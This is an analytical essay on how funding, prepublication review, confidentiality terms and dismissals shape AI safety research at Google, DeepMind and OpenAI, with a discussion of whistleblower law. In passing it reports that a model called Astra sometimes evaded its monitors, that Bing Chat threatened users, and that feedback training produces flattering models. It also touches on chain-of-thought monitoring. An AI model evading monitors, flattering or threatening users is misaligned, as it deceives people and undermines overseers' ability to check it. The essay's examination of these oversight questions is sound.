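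Funding can affect which questions researchers study. In a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry, 40 per cent concerned lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Each project might be sound, but together they draw attention away from the sponsors' products. One developer told Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues that companies often run social impact evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Convenience can also affect what researchers study. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that openly offensive statements by a language model are easier to find and remove than subtle prejudice, so researchers may neglect the subtler problem.

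*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how much the set-up of a test can affect its result. One way of splitting up a task and merging the answers lowered Claude Opus's overall safety score by 15.5 percentage points, while a set-up with several cooperating AI agents lowered it by 1.3. A team that tried both could defend either as realistic. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that turn text into numbers for search. Most developers reported scores above the same model's median score across different instructions. They may have done so without intending to mislead anyone, by reporting the instruction that worked best during development.

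People tend to look harder for mistakes in a result they dislike. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. The team accepts a reassuring result at once, but after an alarming one it suspects a fault, repeats the test and accepts the second result. If the two runs are independent, the dangerous model passes 36 per cent of the time. This can happen even if each repeat seemed like good scientific practice and all the reported numbers are genuine.

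When the most worried safety researchers resign, the average view of the company's work among its staff becomes more favourable, although nobody has changed their mind. Hiring can have the same effect, because people who consider the work reckless are unlikely to apply. But hiring may also favour caution, because a company known for its interest in safety may attract people who worry more than most. Outsiders cannot easily see how this selection affects a company's judgement, and rules on shareholdings would not remove the effect.

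### From drug trials to AI safety tests

Medicine guards against some of these problems in ways that AI companies often do not. Drug companies generally have to register a trial and its main outcome in advance, so outsiders can notice if the published paper emphasizes a different outcome. A regulator also examines the evidence before the drug goes on sale. At an AI company, the staff who run a safety test may also choose it and decide what counts as passing, and no US regulator has to approve the model's release.

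Safety frameworks only partly substitute for preregistration. A threshold that a company publishes in advance resembles a registered outcome, but the company can change it and usually has much discretion over the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI for making no firm commitment to let third parties replicate its evaluations. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found no link to a preregistered plan for any of the 635 benchmarks they examined, although some plans may exist outside the sources they searched.

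These differences suggest that there is more opportunity for bias at AI companies than in drug trials, where it persists despite the protections. But outsiders can test a released AI model within days and at modest cost, whereas repeating a drug trial takes patients, money and often years. A company that exaggerates the safety of a public model therefore risks quick exposure. This check is much weaker for models that only company staff use, and for dangers that appear only once the safeguards fail.

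Applying Lundh's ratio of 1.27 to AI safety reports would also be a mistake, because it concerns whether a treatment works, which is closer to a capability score. The nearest medical equivalent of a safety test is a study's findings on harms, but the review had only four papers on these and could not establish a difference in either direction. The medical evidence is good reason to expect money to affect research, but it can't be used to estimate how much money distorts AI safety judgements.

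Researchers could adopt the protections without waiting for such an estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing one main outcome in advance and declaring any support from the company whose product is being tested, including free access to its models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows that some of these protections are practical for safety research. Its researchers registered their design and analysis before collecting data, published their code and repeated the analysis without the model that gave them a conflict of interest.

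### The case for research by insiders

Defenders of company research reply that insiders know the systems best. They can examine a model before release, see how the company trained it and test it without safeguards. Most outside evaluators have no more access than ordinary users, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Some facts, such as how much computing power a company used or how it treated the workers who labelled its data, are almost impossible to establish without the company's help.

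Industry has also produced much of the safety research now in use, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rule that discounted all work by people with a financial interest would exclude this research. The Cochrane review gives the defenders some support, since industry-sponsored trials were better blinded than the others. Even Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical research on these systems is nearly impossible unless the companies grant access.

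Insiders' knowledge of a model is a good reason to have them run tests, but a weaker one for letting them alone interpret the results. Someone who understands a model better than anyone else can still be too generous about its flaws. An outsider with the full data can correct some of that bias without knowing the system as well as the insider does.

Only eight of 40 technical reports on freely downloadable language models included any third-party evaluation, according to *The novelty exposed* (2026). Knowledge of what went wrong can also stay inside a company. After Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the incident, Casper and colleagues write. Its engineers were probably best placed to explain the failure, but other researchers could not learn from what they knew.

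## Company review of research before publication

Scientists at an AI company usually need its permission to publish their research. The company's check before publication, called prepublication review, protects trade secrets, but it also lets managers who want a product to succeed influence what the public learns about the product's flaws.

### How the review works

Google's review process in 2020 is the best documented. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation published in Insurance Journal, describes how it worked. Researchers submitted papers to the company before sending them to a conference or journal, and reviewers checked them for trade secrets and similar problems. Researchers whose papers touched on a sensitive topic also had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams.

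Reviewers could ask researchers to soften wording or remove a passage. Review sometimes took a long time, and for one paper the researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. Senior managers could also step in shortly before publication, and Google could ask authors to withdraw a paper it had already approved.

Scientists could argue with the reviewers, but the investigation described no way to appeal to anyone independent of management. Those who still disagreed had to accept the changes, drop the paper or leave the company. If they left, confidentiality terms might still stop them from publishing the results elsewhere.

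### Secrets and reputation

Companies have good reasons to review papers. A draft may reveal how to train an unreleased model or describe an attack on AI systems that any reader could copy. Reviewers can often remove such details without changing the main finding. Reputational objections, by contrast, concern the finding itself or how bad it makes the company look.

One way to tell whether a requested change protects confidential information or the company's image is to ask whether the reviewer would still request it if the results were favorable. A reviewer would want a secret training method removed however well the model performed, but would not need to ask for a more positive tone if the results were already good.

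Legal objections are harder to classify. In December 2020 Google published a paper by its researchers showing that AI systems can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. A person familiar with the draft told Reuters that it had explained how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, and that the authors removed the discussion of legal risks after company reviews. A company understandably does not want to publish what a court might treat as an admission. The published paper still described the technical flaw, but no longer explained why a regulator might care about it.

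Protecting security and trade secrets can also conflict with safety research. In The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a person who knew of past dealings with AI companies said that outsiders may need the very information a company considers secret to judge a model's risk.

### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google introduced the extra review in June 2020, according to three employees. It covered dozens of sensitive topics, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles, and systems that recommend content. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

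Insurance Journal reported that, in at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about the kind of AI YouTube uses to recommend videos. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide "the real challenges". The authors removed every reference to Google products. They had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation in their draft, but wrote in the published version that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. The published version also left out the credit to Google researchers, and the reporters could not determine why. Readers therefore had little reason to suspect that Google had influenced the paper.

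In another case, a source said, authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at the reviewers' request.

Four staff researchers believed that Google was starting to interfere with important studies of possible harms. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if the company blocked papers for reasons that good peer review would not support. Google declined to comment on the investigation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That number is good evidence against a general ban on the subject, but it doesn't show how reviewers changed those papers or how many others they stopped.

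### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Mitchell. In 2020 she and her co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of large language models. They criticised the energy these models consume and the use of training data too large for anyone to check for racist and sexist content. They also argued that the models drew research effort away from other approaches and could produce convincing misinformation. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) pointed out that Google used a language model in its search engine, its main source of income.

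Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and Google approved it the next day, according to Vice. Managers later told her to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google authors. Gebru offered to take her name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and if it set up a more transparent process. She wrote that she would otherwise leave after making arrangements for her team. Google said it had accepted her resignation and brought it forward. Gebru says Google fired her.

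Dean's stated reasons were that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased, and that the authors had allowed one day for the review when Google required two weeks.

Critics disputed both reasons. MIT Technology Review found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the research that Dean said was missing. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference would also have done its own peer review. On the deadline, Gebru's supporters cited internal data showing that most approvals came just before a deadline and 41 per cent after it. If they were right, Google held Gebru to a rule that it regularly let others break.

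Gebru said in Data Center Dynamics that she had consulted more than 30 researchers and kept the public relations and policy team informed over two months. According to Columbia Journalism Review, she then received feedback through a confidential document sent to the human resources department. Fortune (2020) reported that she called the process opaque and irregular.

It is unclear whether the paper went through the "sensitive topics" review or why Google objected to it after approving it. Managers may have sincerely considered it poor scholarship. But when anonymous reviewers apply an unwritten standard after approval, outsiders cannot tell whether the objection is scientific or meant to protect a product.

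The dispute also damaged trust in Google's other research. VentureBeat (2020) reported that more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest and that some outside computer scientists refused to review the company's papers for conferences. Dean said Google was working to improve its review process. Emily Bender, a co-author and tenured professor at the University of Washington, could discuss the paper publicly, but she asked journalists not to name her Google co-authors because she feared repercussions for them.

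### Stricter rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarised the report as saying that researchers needed several approvals and that the company could hold some papers back for six months. DeepMind blocked other papers entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

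Much of this restriction on publishing was ordinary commercial secrecy. In 2017, Google published the design behind today's language models, and rivals built their products on it. That gave Google a reason to keep its next discovery to itself.

Secrecy doesn't explain all the reported decisions, however. Researchers said the company also held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. It seems to have done this to protect its reputation. But the researchers said it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which would hardly have embarrassed Google. In that case, it may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with a competitor, or to leave time for the flaws to be fixed.

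Even delaying a finding can make it much less useful. If Google's customers switch to new models as quickly as Anthropic's do, a six-month delay could keep customers from reading about a model's weaknesses until most of them have switched to its successor.

Google relaxed a related rule in 2026 by removing from new employees' contracts a lifelong ban on criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The change affects what people may say after they leave but doesn't affect which papers they may publish while they work there.

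### Publishing limits at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on their readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was hard for him to write about everything he considered important.

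He thought it reasonable for companies to limit what their staff publish, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much". He acknowledged that working at OpenAI had probably biased his analysis. He did not accuse the company of suppressing a particular result. OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next project with money and early access to models, and assured him that it would not review the work before publication. He had not yet decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence. The offer suggests that OpenAI was willing to give up control over some research, at least once the researcher no longer spoke for the company.

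Companies can also put pressure on researchers without a formal review. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-authoring an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was not an employee, and her paper had already been published. But a researcher who hears of such a rebuke may leave criticism of the company out of a draft before any reviewer sees it.

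A second dispute concerned research on jobs and the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Wired reported that he had told colleagues of a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of his team had also left. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about job losses and preferred positive findings, such as an estimate that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

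Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want them to avoid difficult subjects. But he wrote that people expected OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it also brought AI into the world. A spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should try to solve the problems its researchers find, or that researchers should wait to publish until the company has a solution to offer. A larger research programme would also fit either side's account, because it could produce more papers and still omit the least welcome results. A blocked draft or a reviewer's written objections would be stronger evidence than the departures and anonymous accounts.

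### Gaps in published research

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of commercial influence in what companies do publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities released between January 2020 and March 2025.

Strauss and colleagues searched paper titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", then used an OpenAI language model to check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half an OpenAI paper.

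Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. The researchers used two language models to estimate that only 15 to 35 per cent of the testing papers dealt substantively with AI systems already in use. Universities gave much more attention to ethics and bias. But safety as a whole made up a larger share of generative AI research at the companies (16 per cent) than at the universities (12 per cent).

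Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers for subjects they considered high-risk once a product is in use. These subjects accounted for about 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The percentages below for each subject are their counts divided by the totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

| Subject | Company papers | Share of company total | University papers | Share of university total |
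|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

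Strauss and colleagues infer that commercial incentives discourage companies from studying or publicising problems that could hurt sales or bring lawsuits. The figures partly fit this explanation. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so companies gain from fixing the problem. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, but on misinformation, which often harms people other than the customer, at about a third of the universities' rate. However, companies and universities devoted the same small share of their papers to persuasion, flattery and addiction, where a company might have the most to hide.

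The keyword search is also a rough measure of risk research, because a paper on using AI to analyse financial news would match "finance" even if it had nothing to do with harm. Only 18 per cent of the finance papers counted as safety research. Several company totals are so small that a few more papers would change the comparison.

The study's main limitation is that it can count only published papers. A paper may be missing because a company blocked it or because nobody wanted to write it. Universities may produce more medical research because many have hospitals, and they may study deployed systems less than they would like because companies hold the data. Strauss and colleagues themselves name an influence other than money, which is many AI researchers' belief that the gravest danger is a future model acting on its own.

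A fall in publications has several possible causes. Google DeepMind's output dropped particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024, which could reflect greater secrecy or the lab's growing responsibility for the Gemini products. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Researchers with new duties may publish less even if the company doesn't block their papers.

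### Unfavourable findings that companies publish

AI companies have published results that make them look bad. Anthropic researchers found that training on human feedback, a method Anthropic and its rivals relied on, tends to produce models that flatter users, probably because people often prefer a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI disclosed that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors and that the company's monitoring had gaps before the attack on Hugging Face.

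These publications are strong evidence that companies do not suppress all bad news. The research on flattery is especially good evidence because Anthropic could probably have withheld the result. An incident report is weaker evidence when the victim was another company that could have told the public anyway.

Companies describe a model's abilities, risks and test results in *system cards*, also called model cards. Strauss and colleagues left these out of their sample, so their study may have undercounted what companies disclose about risks. But a system card usually accompanies a model that the company has decided to sell. It also presents the company's collective view, so a researcher who disagrees may still need permission to publish a separate analysis.

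Companies have also sometimes released products before publishing these documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had earlier published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the Gemini delay (Nolan, 2025). A late report can still help researchers, but customers who want to use the model at launch have to make that decision without it.

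### Proposed publication rules

Gebru's conditions in 2020 were a start on reform. They would have required Google to tell authors who reviewed their paper and how, and to make the process transparent. A company could go further by listing in writing the acceptable reasons for changing a paper, such as protecting personal data, trade secrets or details of an attack, and requiring reviewers to name the reason for each request. Reviewers would then find it hard to justify demanding a more positive tone, although a manager could still describe an embarrassing result as a trade secret.

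Time limits would help with papers that reviewers neither approve nor refuse. If reviewers missed the deadline, the authors could submit the paper. A serious security objection would have to suspend the deadline, because the paper could otherwise show attackers how to exploit a flaw before anyone had fixed it. The company could require a named official to renew the objection every month, so that a temporary delay did not become permanent by default.

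An appeal would be useful only if someone other than the original reviewers heard it. Another research manager might understand the paper but might also own shares in the company and answer to the same executives. An outside scientist bound by confidentiality would be more independent. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee could hear appeals about safety findings. This would also alert its members to research that managers did not want to publish.

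Authors could also have the right to state in the paper that the company required changes. OpenAI already says that outside evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions to their reports, according to The Indian Express. A similar note on the recommendation paper would have disclosed Google's request for a different tone without revealing any secret. But a company might block the whole paper to avoid the note.

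To discourage such refusals, companies could publish how many papers their staff submitted for review each year and how many the reviewers changed, delayed or rejected, with the subjects and reasons. Researchers could then compare, for example, how often reviewers blocked papers on misinformation with how often they blocked papers on accuracy. These figures would not include papers that scientists never wrote because they expected a refusal.

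Strauss and colleagues propose a way for university researchers to investigate an AI product's effects and publish the results without the company's approval. Companies would give outsiders access to records of how their AI systems behave in use, with protection for users' privacy. Approved academics could study limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would receive some protection from lawsuits, because the records might contain evidence of harm.

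## Confidentiality terms, dismissals and whistleblower law

A scientist whose company will not publish a finding may want to tell someone else about it. Contracts and company rules restrict what the scientist may say, but whistleblower laws limit how far the company can enforce those restrictions.

### What the rules forbid

A *confidentiality agreement* forbids an employee from revealing the company's private information, whether it is flattering or damaging, and usually still applies after the employee leaves. A *non-disparagement clause* forbids a person from criticising the company, even using public information. A *leaks policy* is an internal rule on who may see or receive sensitive material and through which channels. The company can usually rewrite this policy without asking its staff, and it can dismiss people who break it.

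A former employee who tells an interviewer that her old company releases its models too quickly, citing only published release dates, breaks a non-disparagement clause but not a confidentiality agreement. If she instead praises the company and quotes an unpublished test result, she breaks only the confidentiality agreement.

Scientists bound by confidentiality terms can still report concerns to some people. US companies may not stop anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law. Scientists can also go to the company's managers or compliance officers. The law gives them much less protection if they talk to journalists, campaigners or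 outside safety researchers.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a lifelong non-disparagement clause and forbade them to mention that the clause existed. Vox reported that month that employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had quit in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he gave up equity worth 85 per cent of his family's net worth rather than sign, but was still bound by a confidentiality agreement.

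Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where those clauses bound both sides.

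Altman's defence is weak evidence of how well the threat worked, because a company never has to take back shares if nearly everyone signs. The change let former staff criticise OpenAI, but they still had to keep its secrets.

An Anthropic co-founder wrote in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had contained clauses like OpenAI's. The co-founder said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

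### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," they wrote, as The Verge Today reported.

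The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

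OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The hotline met only part of the request, because the signatories also wanted staff to be able to take concerns to independent experts outside the company. The dispute at OpenAI two years later centred on this channel.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that they had filed a complaint about the company's restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. They asked the SEC to inspect all such agreements, fine OpenAI for each unlawful one and make the company tell current and former staff about their rights. OpenAI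 said that its whistleblower policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed its non-disparagement terms.

Five senators wrote to Altman about the matter on 22 July, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*, and Senator Chuck Grassley later asked whether OpenAI was silencing its staff. *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman* gives an example of why such disclosures matter. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, and admitted it only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

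### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in early October 2026. All three had contributed to an influential 2025 paper on monitoring models by reading their chain of thought.

Korbak had studied this problem in Astra and was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, also worked on the investigation and tested models for misalignment. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases.

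*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reconstructs the events. That summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni said that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

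Korbak argued that METR needed more access for its investigation, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's internal messaging system and the private messaging app Signal.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to look for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies that he leaked confidential information to The Information.

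### OpenAI's statements and the researchers' answers

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams. After they published a letter defending themselves, the company added that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", Financial Express reported. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to contact with METR.

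The researchers describe what OpenAI told them rather differently.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's reply on this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; use of unsanctioned channels and disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job; he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing; disappearing messages are a basic security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
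| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations; disappearing messages | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared intellectual property | The same reply about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she had asked the IT staff to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported this within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

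In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied being the source for The Information's article. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree to limit designs that people cannot monitor. They also said colleagues were spreading a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them. They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

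They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its staff and outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. Korbak believes the company dismissed him because he had warned that it was losing the ability to monitor its models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

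### What neither side has documented

OpenAI has not published the results of its investigation, the policies it believes the researchers broke, or a description of the information they allegedly mishandled. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), The Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models, whereas Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned its infrastructure's architecture. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns.

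The researchers have not published the proposal that Balesni sent to Greenblatt, the authorisation he says he had, or their Signal messages. Some of those messages no longer exist, so OpenAI may be unable to prove that the messages contained secrets, and the researchers may be unable to prove otherwise.

The dismissals could plausibly have resulted from OpenAI's search for a leak rather than an effort to silence critics. But the company could also have found a real breach of policy and punished the people involved more harshly because it considered them troublesome. To tell whether it did, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treats other staff who use Signal or open the wrong email.

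The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November, although the former researchers considered the conditions unacceptable, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Unclear rules on outside safety groups

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, their former colleagues don't know which acts led to the dismissals. The reason could be a particular document, the use of Signal, or too many conversations with METR. Cautious employees will avoid all of these, including the conversations that OpenAI wants them to have. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

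Even a small risk of dismissal can be enough to keep a researcher quiet. Suppose she would lose $5 million in unvested shares if dismissed, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that messaging an outside assessor would turn out to be a dismissal offence. Sending the message has an expected cost to her of $50,000, while the benefit goes almost entirely to other people. In this illustrative case, she might not send it even if she thinks the company is probably sincere.

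Outside assessors particularly need information from employees. They can request the records they know about, but often only an employee can tell them that a test behaved strangely or that an important log is missing. If employees stop volunteering this information, the assessors may not notice.

The uncertainty at OpenAI predates the 2026 dismissals. In April 2024 the company dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

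Companies have secrets to protect, and an outside safety researcher may talk to several rivals. A clear rule could allow for this. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories such as model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Staff may still disagree about what belongs in a category, but they can check the list before they send a message.

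In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain the dismissals. He sees the researchers' request for clear rules on outside contacts as an important early test of the company's intentions. OpenAI could publish such rules without revealing anything about the three. It has promised to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, but that would reassure staff more if they knew what counted as a mistake.

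### Inquiries after the dismissals

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). Unlike a subpoena, a letter from individual members does not oblige a company to answer.

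Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. If the account is right, it weakens the argument that staff do not need to talk to outsiders because they can speak freely inside the company.

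California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Neither claim is about retaliation against employees, so the court could decide the case without ruling on the dismissals. But Bonta also blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and the lawsuit may bring out documents about how OpenAI handled warnings. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and that Bonta is singling it out for a problem common to all major AI companies.

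### California's SB 53

The most specific US protection for AI whistleblowers is in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a breach of it. Only "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk and the company has broken no law. The institute considers this definition ambiguous. A safety tester would probably qualify, but an engineer who notices a danger while repairing a training run might not.

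Early drafts of California's AI safety law also covered contractors. The final text leaves out many job roles, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Legislators removed a provision on third-party audits, which might have given outside assessors legal recognition.

According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), the act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe, not proof, that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" of this kind.

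Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when researchers told it to, so this probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident. A covered employee could still report the result if it gave reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe.

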